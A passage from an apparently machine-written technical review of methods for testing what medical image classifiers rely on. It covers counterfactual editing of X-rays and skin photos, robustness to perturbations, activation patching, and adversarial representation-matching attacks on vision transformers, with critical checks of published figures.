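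The polyp classifier with 99.7% accuracy and a pointing-game score of 0.36 is harder to interpret. Its attention map may contain artefacts, or the classifier may use valid signs outside the annotated boxes or rely on a shortcut. A tester would have to edit out the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes, because comparing the map with more annotations would not show which explanation is correct.

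## Editing the image to see which changes the model responds to

A relevance map doesn't show whether the prediction would change if the highlighted region looked different. To find out, a tester gives the model two versions of an image that differ in only one respect. The prediction should change if the edit removes a collapsed lung from an X-ray, but not if it removes the chest drain, adjusts the brightness or compresses the file.

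Both versions of the image show the same patient, so differences in age, sex or hospital cannot explain the result. The subgroup comparisons described earlier use different patients, who may differ in other ways. Patients without a drain, for example, often have smaller collapses.

### Measuring a pair

For an image x and its edited version x′, the tester calculates how far the score for the diagnosis and the representation move:

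Δs = s(x′) − s(x)

d = 1 − cos(z, z′)

Here z and z′ are the two representations. The score s should be the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because large changes are hard to see in probabilities near 0 or 1. The log odds fall by 1.65 when p falls from 0.99 to 0.95, but by only 0.41 when p falls from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the second fall in p is larger.

The tester can then divide the average size of Δs for edits that should matter by its average size for edits that should not, and do the same for d. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 3.0, or a probability of 95%, to an X-ray showing a collapsed lung and a drain.

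| Edit | Should it matter? | New score | Δs | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the collapse, keep the drain | Yes | 2.6 | −0.4 | 0.01 |
| Remove the drain, keep the collapse | No | −0.2 | −3.2 | 0.08 |
| Compress the file | No | 2.9 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

The ratio is 0.4/1.65 = 0.24 for the score and 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for the representation. Both are far below 1, so this classifier responds mainly to things it should ignore. Compression moves the representation twice as far as removing the disease does but hardly affects the score, so the classification head evidently makes little use of the numbers that compression changes.

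A ratio can be misleading because it depends on how strong the edits are. A tester who compresses the file only slightly will get a better ratio from the same model. The ratio also doesn't show whether a score rose or fell, and removing a disease from the image should lower the score for that disease. A report should therefore list the changes for each edit as well as the ratio.

### Covering a region or filling it in

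Masking is the simplest edit. The tester covers a region with a constant colour or blurs it, then measures how much the classifier's score changes. If covering the lesion has no effect, the classifier probably didn't need it. If the score changes, the cause may be the missing lesion or the unfamiliar patch of colour. For example, a white rectangle on a lung can look like fluid, though a black one doesn't resemble any disease. Masking cannot test features that cover the whole image, such as a colour tint.

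Inpainting fills the covered region with plausible content that matches its surroundings, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi did when they replaced the printed corner of an X-ray with tissue. But the generative model that fills the region has also learned from medical images, and may have learned the same shortcuts as the classifier. If nearly every drain in its training data accompanies a collapsed lung, asking it to remove the collapse may also remove the drain. The score will then fall even if the classifier detects only drains, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it detects the disease.

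### Removing the disease but keeping the drain

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, developed an editing method to prevent this. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images. During training, the model receives images mixed with noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The original image is x₀, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. The model learns to predict ε using text, such as a radiologist's summary of the X-ray. The researchers trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays from three public collections.

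To edit an X-ray, they add noise to it and record the values that would let the model rebuild the original. They then rebuild it step by step with a new text, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal chest X-ray. Two masks control what changes:

- The edit mask covers the collapsed lung. In this region, the model predicts the noise with and without the text, and the researchers multiply the difference by 15 to strengthen the text's effect.
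- The keep mask covers the drain. After each step, they restore the original values in this region.

Outside both masks, the model can make small adjustments without the text, so that the edited region has no visible border.

The researchers also use BioViL-T, a model that represents X-rays and reports as comparable vectors, to filter out bad edits. They discard an edit if the cosine similarity between the change in the image's vector and the change in the text's vector is below 0.2. This filter can catch an edit that failed to remove the disease, but the researchers warn that it cannot detect some editing artefacts and that BioViL-T may be biased.

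They tested two pairs of classifiers. In each pair, one had learned from data with a strong shortcut and the other from better data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, ill and healthy patients from different collections | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, ill and healthy patients from the same collection | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained where drains nearly always mean a collapse | 93.3% | 17.9% |
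| Collapsed lung, also trained to outline collapses and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

Only 16 of the real test images for collapsed lungs showed a drain and no collapse, and editing produced 628 more. The first classifier still usually predicted a collapse on these. The two collapsed-lung classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on real images, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them.

The edited sets contain only images from which the disease has been removed, so the two columns measure somewhat different things. A classifier that simply reports disease too often would also do badly in the second column. The better-trained classifiers are an essential control, because they would have failed too if the edits had left most of the disease visible. But the control doesn't exclude every artefact, because the weaker classifiers might respond to traces of editing that don't affect the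 others.

Pérez-García and colleagues also show why the masks are necessary. When they used LANCE, an editing method that relies on text alone, removing a collapsed lung also removed the drain and reduced the contrast. To check whether edits left the anatomy in place, they added fluid in the lungs to healthy X-rays, used another network to outline the lungs, and compared its outlines with the original ones. The Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, was 95.5% before editing, 93.9% after editing with their masks and 80.1% after editing with text alone.

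### Searching for the changes that matter to a classifier

A tester has to suspect that drains matter before trying to remove one from an image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used generative models to search for changes that affect a classifier's output. The resulting counterfactual images show how a photograph could be changed so that the classifier gives a different answer.

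The researchers examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps. For each classifier, the researchers trained one generative model on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which dermatologists take through a magnifying instrument. Each generative model learned to turn an image into two realistic versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Any change that the generative model makes to every image appears in both versions, so comparing them with each other, instead of with the original, avoids mistaking that change for one that affects the classifier.

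The researchers discarded versions that did not produce the intended label or had visible artefacts. Two dermatologists then independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had labelled malignant, and recorded the differences. The analysis covered thousands of images.

For every classifier, the image pairs differed most often in how dark the lesion was. Darker lesions usually led to a malignant prediction, which agrees with how dermatologists judge them. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. The pairs also differed in the skin around the lesion. Hair, brown spots and a pink tint affected several classifiers, sometimes in opposite directions. A relevance map would probably miss a tint because the tint covers the whole image.

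The images in a generated pair may differ in several ways at once, and how often a difference appears doesn't show how strongly it affects the score. The researchers therefore tested the pink tint separately by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. When the images were pinker, a classifier called DeepDerm predicted benign more often and another, Scanoma, predicted malignant more often, as the generated pairs had suggested. This is strong evidence that both classifiers use colour balance, which depends on the lighting and the camera. The researchers couldn't confirm most of the other differences this way because there was no reliable way to change only one at a time.

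Similar methods exist for other kinds of image. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal scans from real ones. A realistic edit can still change more than the tester intended. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* also checks the size of the response. Its generator changes the shape and position of vertebrae by specified amounts, and the transformer's disease score rose with the severity of the abnormality. A steady rise is more convincing than a single change of label, though the same researchers built both the generator and the classifier.

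### Changes that should not matter

Clinical images vary in brightness, sharpness and compression, and a representation should change little when only these differ. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested this on everyday photographs. They used four vision transformers and two ResNets from the CLIP and DINOv2 families and applied nine kinds of change, such as compression, blur and noise. For each photograph and kind of change, they computed the representations at several strengths and found the two that were least alike:

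R = (1 − smallest cosine similarity) / 2

R is 0 if all versions have the same representation. They also scaled each representation to length 1 and measured the radius r of the smallest ball that contains them all.

In the CLIP family, the vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of roughly similar size under every kind of change. No training method was best for every kind of change. For example, in two transformers of the same size, compression gave an average radius of 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, while out-of-focus blur gave 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

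Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are generally not robust, but these radii are hard to interpret without knowing the cosine similarity between ordinary pairs of photographs in the same network. If an image has radius r, any two of its versions have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 2r², which is 0.957 for r = 0.146.

The effect on accuracy is easier to judge. The table shows ImageNet results for a CLIP classifier that was not trained on ImageNet labels and for a linear classifier on DINOv2.

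| Change | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Blur as if through rough glass | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Changes that moved the representations further also lowered accuracy more, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 across the nine kinds of change. A hospital could therefore use unlabelled images to find which changes are likely to lower accuracy, although nobody has shown that the relationship is as strong for medical images.

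The same researchers also fine-tuned CLIP to give compressed and original photographs similar representations. When they trained only for this goal, the average radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16% because nothing in the training preserved the differences between photographs. When they also trained the network to keep its representations close to the original ones, accuracy was 68.0%. A paired test therefore needs edits that should change the model's response as well as edits that should not.

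#### Pathology models

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models and two ResNets with eleven kinds of image change, including noise, staining, blur and rotation. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier to detect cancer in tiles from four collections. They measured the AUC at increasing strengths of each change and averaged the results into a score called the Perturbation Performance Index (PPI).

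The pathology models were more robust than the ResNets. PPI was about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur and geometric changes such as rotation, 0.6 to 0.75 for changes in stain and colour, and only 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression. Larger models did better only up to about 300 to 600 million parameters. The pathology models had also learned from huge collections of tissue images, so the comparison doesn't show that the transformer design made them more robust.

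For each tile, the researchers searched within a set limit for the version of the change that most increased the classifier's error, so the low scores do not reflect ordinary noise. This search explains how some scores could fall below 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Random noise can make a classifier guess, but making it systematically wrong usually takes a search. The results therefore show how badly a model can fail within the limit, and a clinic would normally see smaller drops in performance.

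Phikon-v2 was among the most robust models in this test but among the worst at separating hospital differences from biological ones in the neighbour tests. A model can therefore be robust to artificial changes to a tile and still group real tiles by hospital. This may be because differences between laboratories combine many small changes that the artificial ones don't reproduce.

#### Choosing realistic changes

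The edits should match the type of image. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 12 general changes and 28 specific to medical images, such as streaks from metal implants on CT scans and reflections in endoscopy. It tested models that outline structures or answer questions about images, not diagnostic classifiers. For the outlining models, 9 of the 15 most damaging changes were specific to medical images, so a test with only general changes would have missed many of the worst failures.

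The fine-tuning method also affected robustness. The overlap between predicted and correct outlines fell by an average of 0.048 in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the network, and by 0.025 in fully fine-tuned models.

A supposedly irrelevant edit can also remove real evidence. Strong blur can erase a microaneurysm, and a change in colour can hide inflammation. If a clinician can no longer see the finding, the prediction should change. The tester should have clinicians check a sample of edited images before counting changed predictions as errors.

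### Edited images may be unlike real ones

The main objection to these tests is that an edited image may look unlike anything the classifier will receive in practice, so a change in the score could be a response to the editing itself. For changes that should not matter, testers can avoid this problem by taking two real images of the same thing instead of editing one.

Comparing scanners on the same specimen is easiest with microscope slides, because a laboratory can scan one slide on several machines. *SCORPION* (2025) provides aligned scans of 48 slides from five scanners, with 480 regions and five real images of each. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) plots representations of slides scanned on several machines and finds that most models group them by scanner instead of by specimen. UNI seemed to be an exception in the plot, but its predictions became considerably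 more consistent across scanners after a repair, so it was also sensitive to the scanner in a way the plot didn't show.

Repeat scans can also show where on a slide the scanner affects a model's predictions most. *UWarp* (2025) compares the predictions of a breast cancer model on 50 samples scanned five times each. The largest differences tended to occur in tissue with densely packed cells, so an average over the whole slide could understate the scanner's effect there.

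The tester should compare the paired scores as well as the AUC. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study of identical slides in which the reliability of the predicted probabilities depended on the scanner, even though the AUC stayed largely stable. For example, if a new scanner adds 1 to every log-odds score, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. But a predicted probability of 40% rises to 64%, which changes that patient's result from negative to positive if the threshold is 50%.

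Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied how these marks affected a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe, using three sets of images with 130 lesions each. According to DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, the test compared the network's output before and after the ink was applied to real skin. The marks raised the melanoma scores and led to more false alarms on harmless moles, as Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports. Since the ink was real, image editing cannot explain this result.

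Repeat images cannot be used to address the objection for edits that remove a disease, because no clinic can photograph the same patient a minute later without the disease. Images from before and after treatment differ in other ways, such as a new drain or scar. A better control is a sham edit, in which the tester runs the same region through the same editor but instructs it to keep the disease. If the score changes as much as it did when the editor removed the disease, the editing process probably caused the change.

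### Changing the computation inside the model

A tester can also change information inside the network instead of editing pixels. If the classification head is left unchanged, this shows whether the classifier uses that information. A linear probe cannot show this because it learns its own weights. Training a new head after the intervention, as Kim and colleagues did, has the same problem.

#### Removing patches

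A vision transformer can process any number of patches, so the tester can delete some of them before the first layer instead of painting over them. The remaining patches keep their position embeddings, and their attention weights rise so that they still add up to 1. In the first section, three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Deleting the first patch raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

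Patches have to be deleted before the first layer, where attention starts to spread each patch's content to the others. An image with missing patches may still differ from the training images, but probably less than one with black squares does. Black squares made relevance maps hard to compare in the experiments by Poolpol and colleagues.

#### Switching off a feature

If a sparse autoencoder has found a feature for chest drains, the tester can subtract that feature from the representation:

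z′ = z − fᵢwᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of the feature in this image and wᵢ is its direction. Subtracting from z itself preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For a linear head with weights h, the score changes by −fᵢ(h · wᵢ). If the feature has a strength of 2 and h · wᵢ is 0.3, the score falls by 0.6. If h is perpendicular to the feature's direction, the score doesn't change, even if a probe can detect drains accurately.

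The result is misleading if the feature's name is inaccurate. A feature named for drains may also respond to collapsed lungs, and switching it off would then remove evidence of both. Zafeiriou and colleagues showed that their model used its prostate cancer features by switching them off, but only the comparison with pathologists' outlines supported the features' names.

#### Replacing an activation

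The tester can also copy part of the computation from one image to another. Suppose an X-ray with a drain gets a score of 3.0 and an edited version without the drain gets −0.2. The tester runs the first image again but replaces the output of one attention head with the output that the same head gave for the edited version. If the score falls to 1.4, the replacement has produced

(1.4 − 3.0) / (−0.2 − 3.0) = 50%

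of the effect of removing the drain. Half of the effect can therefore pass through this head. Replacing the whole class token after the last layer would always give 100%, so only replacements of smaller parts or in earlier layers are informative.

Copied values have an advantage over zeros because the network produces them for some image. Setting a head's output to zero may create a combination of values that no image would produce, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

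A large effect is better evidence than a small one, because several heads may carry the same information. Muhumuza and Kalenzi concluded that this was true of the printed text on X-rays. If removing the text from the image changes the score, a tester can replace the outputs of several heads together to find which heads carry the information.

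## Searching for tiny changes that give one image the representation of another

The edits in the previous section changed something a person could name, such as a drain or the brightness. A tester can also use an algorithm to find whatever change moves the representation furthest, including changes too faint to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example if it makes the network give a wrong answer. Shams and colleagues used this kind of search on vision transformers for medical images and concluded from the results that the representations are not semantically meaningful.

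### How the search works

Projected representation matching (PRM) starts from an original image, such as a photograph of a healthy eye, and a target image, such as a photograph of a diseased one. It looks for a version of the original that looks the same but has the representation of the target. If f is the network up to its representation and x̃ is the altered image, the search minimises

L(x̃) = ½ |f(x̃) − f(x_target)|²

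Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. PRM keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. It repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. This is Jᵀ(f(x̃) − f(x_target)), where the Jacobian matrix J lists how fast each number in the representation changes with each pixel value.
2. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate, from the pixel values.
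3. Find every pixel value that is now more than ε away from its original value, and move it back to the limit. This is the projection in the method's name.

The search stops when the two representations are close enough or after a set number of steps.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both with the value 0.50, and the network represents it as a single number, 3x₁ − 2x₂. The original image's representation is 0.50, and the target's is 0.60. The gradient is (0.50 − 0.60) × (3, −2) = (−0.3, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the pixels move to 0.53 and 0.48. If each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.02, the first pixel is set back to 0.52. The new representation is 3 × 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.60, which matches the target.

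A real network needs many more steps. Shams and colleagues report about 8,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,500 at 0.09. The search requires access to the network's weights but doesn't use the classification head, so a successful search affects every classifier built on the same representation.

### Why tiny changes can add up

A retinal photograph of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 values. Suppose a linear model multiplies each value by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. Someone then changes every value by ε = 0.02, about 5 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary image file.

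If each value goes up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, every change pushes the output in the same direction. The output shifts by

442,368 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 8.85

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel. The typical shift is then

√442,368 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.013

The two altered photographs differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, yet one shift is 665 times as large as the other. Random changes would almost never produce even a shift of 1, which is 75 standard deviations from zero. The ratio between the two shifts grows with image size. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the shifts would be 3.01 and 0.0078, a ratio of 388.

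Real networks are not linear, so this example explains only part of the effect. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues ran an earlier version of the search on convolutional networks. They then repeated it with a linear approximation, replacing the network with its Jacobian at the original image. This linear search never brought the altered image closer to the target than 80% of the starting distance, while the full search got much closer. The full search recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can adjust as the network's response changes.

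### What Shams and colleagues found

Shams and colleagues tested MIL-VT, the retinal network from the first section, on APTOS2019 and on RFMiD, a collection of 1,900 retinal photographs labelled as normal or diseased. They also tested MedViT, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, on small images of blood cells (bloodMNIST) and skin lesions (dermaMNIST). For each original image, they chose a target image with a different label. The match rate is the share of altered images to which the classifier assigned the target's true label.

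| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Match rate | Cosine similarity to target | Cosine similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | 81.3% | 5.0–6.0% | 73.9–76.4% | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| RFMiD | 87.2% | 26.0–27.0% | 73.0–74.0% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| bloodMNIST | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| dermaMNIST | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The ranges for the retinal collections cover two values of ε (0.02 and 0.10) and both of MIL-VT's representations, and neither choice made much difference. *Semantic Understanding of Vision Transformer Representation Spaces for Enhanced Medical Image* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that accuracy falls by more than 60%. That holds for three of the four datasets, but on dermaMNIST accuracy fell by 22.8 points.

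To check that the alterations were faint, the researchers used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the average difference between two images. The PSNR was 42.55 decibels between the original and altered APTOS2019 photographs, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.75% of the brightness range. It was 28.66 decibels, or 3.7%, between the altered photographs and their targets. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.972 between the altered photographs and their originals and 0.764 between the altered photographs and their targets. The results on RFMiD were similar.

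On bloodMNIST, the PSNR of 55.53 decibels corresponds to a change of 0.17% of the pixel range, less than half a step in an ordinary image file. Saving the altered image would round away some of this change, so a tester should save and reload each image before measuring the effect. Shams and colleagues do not report doing this. They also did not ask clinicians to compare the images, although their measurements make it plausible that few people would notice a difference.

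#### Checking the figures

The fall in accuracy on retinal photographs is too large to be due to chance. Shams and colleagues do not state how many pairs they used, but the percentages for APTOS2019 are all consistent with 199 pairs and those for RFMiD with 200. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points for an accuracy of 5% and ±6 points for 27%. The difference between 5.0% and 6.0% on APTOS2019 is two photographs, which is too small to establish which of MIL-VT's two representations is more stable.

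RFMiD has only two labels, and the target always has the other one, so every wrong answer counts as a match. Accuracy and match rate therefore add up to 100% in every row, and either can be calculated from the other.

On dermaMNIST, the two figures add up to 125%. If every target had a different label from its original, the total could not exceed 100%, because no prediction can be correct for both. At least a quarter of the pairs must have shared a label, unless the two figures come from different images. The bloodMNIST figures add up to 103.3%, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale. When a pair shares a label, even a perfect match would not make a correct diagnosis wrong, so the 22.8-point fall on dermaMNIST probably understates the effect.

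Shams and colleagues also write that they matched the representations closely in every case, and that the match rate is below 100% mainly because the classifier makes mistakes. If an altered photograph had exactly the target's representation, the classifier would give both the same label. The classifier is right for 87.2% of RFMiD photographs, so the match rate should be about 87%, but it was 73–74%. Either the selected photographs were harder to classify than average or some of the matches were incomplete.

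The cosine similarities suggest that the matches are incomplete, although the paper describes the matched representations as "nearly identical". A cosine similarity of 0.84 means an angle of 33 degrees. If both vectors have the same length, the distance between them is 57% of that length. For RFMiD, where the similarity is 0.77, the distance is 68%. The plots of the matches show only the six directions in which the representations vary most, so they could hide the remaining differences.

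Whether 0.84 is close depends on the network, as the first section explained. Shams and colleagues don't report the similarity between unaltered photographs of the same or different grades. If two ordinary photographs of severe disease have an average similarity of 0.80, an altered photograph at 0.84 fits in among them. If the average is 0.97, the altered photograph is an outlier that happens to fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

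### Directions that matter to the network and directions that don't

Three of the researchers had explained why such a search should work in an earlier study of everyday photographs. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, examined a large vision transformer from ImageBind, a model that gives images, text and other data comparable representations. It turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. For a small change Δx, they approximate the network by

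f(x + Δx) ≈ f(x) + J Δx

The Jacobian J has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. Each row can rule out at most one dimension, so there are at least 149,504 dimensions in which a small change to the image has no effect on the representation. Salman and colleagues call these dimensions the null space. The remaining directions form the normal space, where the representation can change quickly, and a few of these directions account for most of the change.

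The researchers measured how far small steps of equal size in different directions move the representation. A step in the direction that the matching search chose moved it about 100 times as far as a step in a random direction, and about 10,000 times as far as a step in a random direction within the null space. The search therefore works by finding the few directions to which the network is most sensitive.

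The researchers could alter photographs of cats so that the model classified them as dogs, racing cars or zebras, and they could also start from random noise. They showed similar results in examples from several other vision transformers. By moving from one local null space to the next, they also constructed paths along which the image changes greatly while the representation stays nearly the same. They conclude that the semantic meaning of these representations is fundamentally limited, and that nobody should use such models for critical applications until developers have dealt with the problem.

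### Does it follow that the representations lack meaning?

The existence of a null space is weak evidence for this conclusion. When a function turns many numbers into few, its input can change in some directions without changing its output, at least wherever a linear approximation holds. MIL-VT has at least 442,368 − 384 = 441,984 independent directions of this kind. Even a perfect representation of retinal disease would have them, because it should not change with the strength of the camera flash, for example.

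The sensitive directions are a more serious problem. Two photographs that no clinician can tell apart should get the same diagnosis, so a representation that places them as far apart as a healthy and a diseased eye is wrong about at least one of them. Shams and colleagues claim that similar images can have different representations and that different images can have similar ones. The altered photograph is an example of both, because it looks like the original but has a representation similar to the target's.

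But the same search also succeeds on other kinds of networks, so its success doesn't show a flaw specific to medical vision transformers. Sabour and colleagues applied it to CaffeNet, a convolutional network for everyday photographs, and let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In 100 random pairs of source and target images, the altered source image never kept its original label and took the target's label 95 times. On other convolutional networks, it took the target's label in 97% to 100% of pairs.

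They also compared the altered images with ordinary ones, which the medical study did not do. In CaffeNet, 71% of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as their target. For only 8%, the distance to the original was smaller than the average distance between two ordinary images of the original's class. The altered images in that network therefore had representations typical of the target's class.

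Sabour and colleagues then repeated the search on copies of CaffeNet with random weights. They measured the distance from the altered image to the target, divided by the distance from the original to the target, at one of the last layers:

| Weights | Remaining distance |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.12 |
| Random, with perpendicular weight vectors | 0.12 |
| Random | 0.26 |

In one of these comparisons, training hardly affected how well the search worked, so the success of a search like PRM can't measure how much a network has learned about its subject. Hand-designed representations have the same weakness. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites work on SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patterns, in which adversarial noise gave any two images nearly identical SIFT representations. It adds that such noise is very unlikely to occur in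 natural images.

Shams and colleagues partly anticipate this point when they write that the vulnerability applies to all models with a similar mapping from images to representations. They see this as a sign that the problem is fundamental. It also means their experiment can't show anything specific to transformers, since they tested no purely convolutional network. The experiment also can't distinguish a representation with much clinical content from one with little, unless the search is harder on some networks than on others.

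Not every network is equally easy to match. When Sabour and colleagues used a version of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the search often ended without getting close to the target at the same layer. A tester who wants to learn more from PRM should therefore compare networks and measure how large a change each one requires. These comparisons would help most:

| Comparison | What it would help to decide |
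|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs with the same grade and with different grades | Whether a similarity of 0.84 is high for this network |
| An untrained copy and a convolutional network | Whether the weakness comes from training or from the transformer design |
| Values of ε well below 0.02 | How small a change is enough |
| Random noise of the same size | Whether the representation is also unstable when nobody searches for a weakness |
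| Targets with the same grade as the original | Whether it takes a smaller change to imitate a similar eye than a clinically different one |

In the third comparison, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.10 changed the outcome for at most two photographs per retinal collection. A limit of 0.02 was evidently already loose, so the experiment doesn't show the ε at which the network begins to fail.

### Fragile features can still predict

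The search may exploit random quirks of the network that have nothing to do with the disease. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that works, so it uses these too.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of 1 and −1, the feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each image:

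average of [min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a texture measure averages 1 in diseased eyes and −1 in healthy ones. The average of y · f(x) is 1, so the feature is useful. If faint changes to the pixels can shift it by 3, the worst-case average is 1 − 3 = −2, and the feature points to the wrong diagnosis. A measure of the total area of haemorrhage might have the same averages, but faint changes could shift it by only 0.1. Its worst-case average is 0.9, so it is both useful and robust.

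To test the idea, the researchers altered everyday photographs slightly so that a trained classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these photographs and tested them on normal ones with correct labels. The new networks did better than guessing, which they could not have done if the alterations had been meaningless.

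Instead, the new networks classified 63.3% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet. Networks trained on normal photographs reached 95.3% and 96.6%. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label. All dogs were labelled as cats, for example, so a network that relied on what a person could see in the training images would consistently give wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet.

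Another of their experiments used the same loss as PRM. They started from an unrelated photograph, altered it until an ordinary network gave it nearly the same representation as a training image, and labelled it with that image's class. The altered photographs tended to look like the originals, but networks trained on them did well on normal test images. Alterations that match one image's representation to another's can therefore carry real information about the label.

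This weakens the inference from "fragile" to "meaningless", but it doesn't show that the fragile features in a retinal photograph are signs of disease. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a trace of the camera could also pass the test if it predicted the label. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but occur together with meaningful ones, as a fine texture might occur with a visible lesion, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also describes adversarial examples that use no predictive feature and only exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights.

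A medical version of the relabelling experiment could help distinguish them. Researchers could alter healthy photographs to match diseased ones and label them as diseased, do the reverse with diseased photographs, and train a new network on the results. If the new network detected disease at another hospital with different equipment, the alterations would probably contain signs of the disease itself. If it worked only at the original hospital, they would more likely contain traces of the camera or the patients.

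Someone can accept Ilyas and colleagues' account of the cause and still agree with Shams and colleagues about clinical meaning. On this view, clinical meaning requires stability, because a sign that no clinician can see and that an invisible change can erase has no place in medical reasoning. Ilyas and colleagues themselves write that as long as a model relies on such features, we can't expect explanations to be both understandable to people and faithful to the model. They conclude that developers have to build human expectations into training.

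This is a reasonable requirement for a representation that a clinician is supposed to interpret, for instance by looking up similar patients. It is less convincing as a test of whether a representation contains any clinical information, because doctors also use measurements of things they can't see, and a predictive texture could turn out to be an early sign of disease. Shams and colleagues' result supports the claim that these representations are unstable when someone deliberately searches for tiny changes that alter them. It doesn't show that findings can't be read from the representations, that the representations organise ordinary photographs badly or that the classifier ignores the lesions.

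### Worst-case and ordinary stability

PRM measures worst-case stability, the effect of the most damaging change within a limit. Ordinary stability is the typical effect of changes that happen in a clinic, such as a new camera or a slightly blurred image. In the linear example, the worst-case change caused a shift of 8.85, while random changes typically caused a shift of 0.013, so we can infer little about one kind of stability from the other.

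Pathology provides the clearest evidence that a real medical model's representation of an image can change when the image's clinical meaning does not. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, constructed a single faint pattern that disrupts the representations of many tissue images. A linear classifier on the frozen vision transformer UNI2-h identified nine kinds of tissue with 97% accuracy. Adding the pattern reduced its accuracy to 12%, close to guessing. Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect on all seven models tested.

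In plots of the unaltered images, the different kinds of tissue form separate clusters, which collapse when the researchers add the pattern. The network's representations were therefore readable and apparently well organised for ordinary images, but very unstable in the worst case. This collapse doesn't prove that the representations had no meaning, since it would then be hard to explain why they separated new patients' tissue so well beforehand. But the neighbour tests show that such clusters can also reflect the laboratory, so good accuracy isn't enough to show that the representations have clinical meaning.

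The pattern also reduced the accuracy of other pathology models whose weights the researchers had not used to construct it. The published version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026), also reports large losses of accuracy for two convolutional models, so the weakness is not specific to vision transformers.

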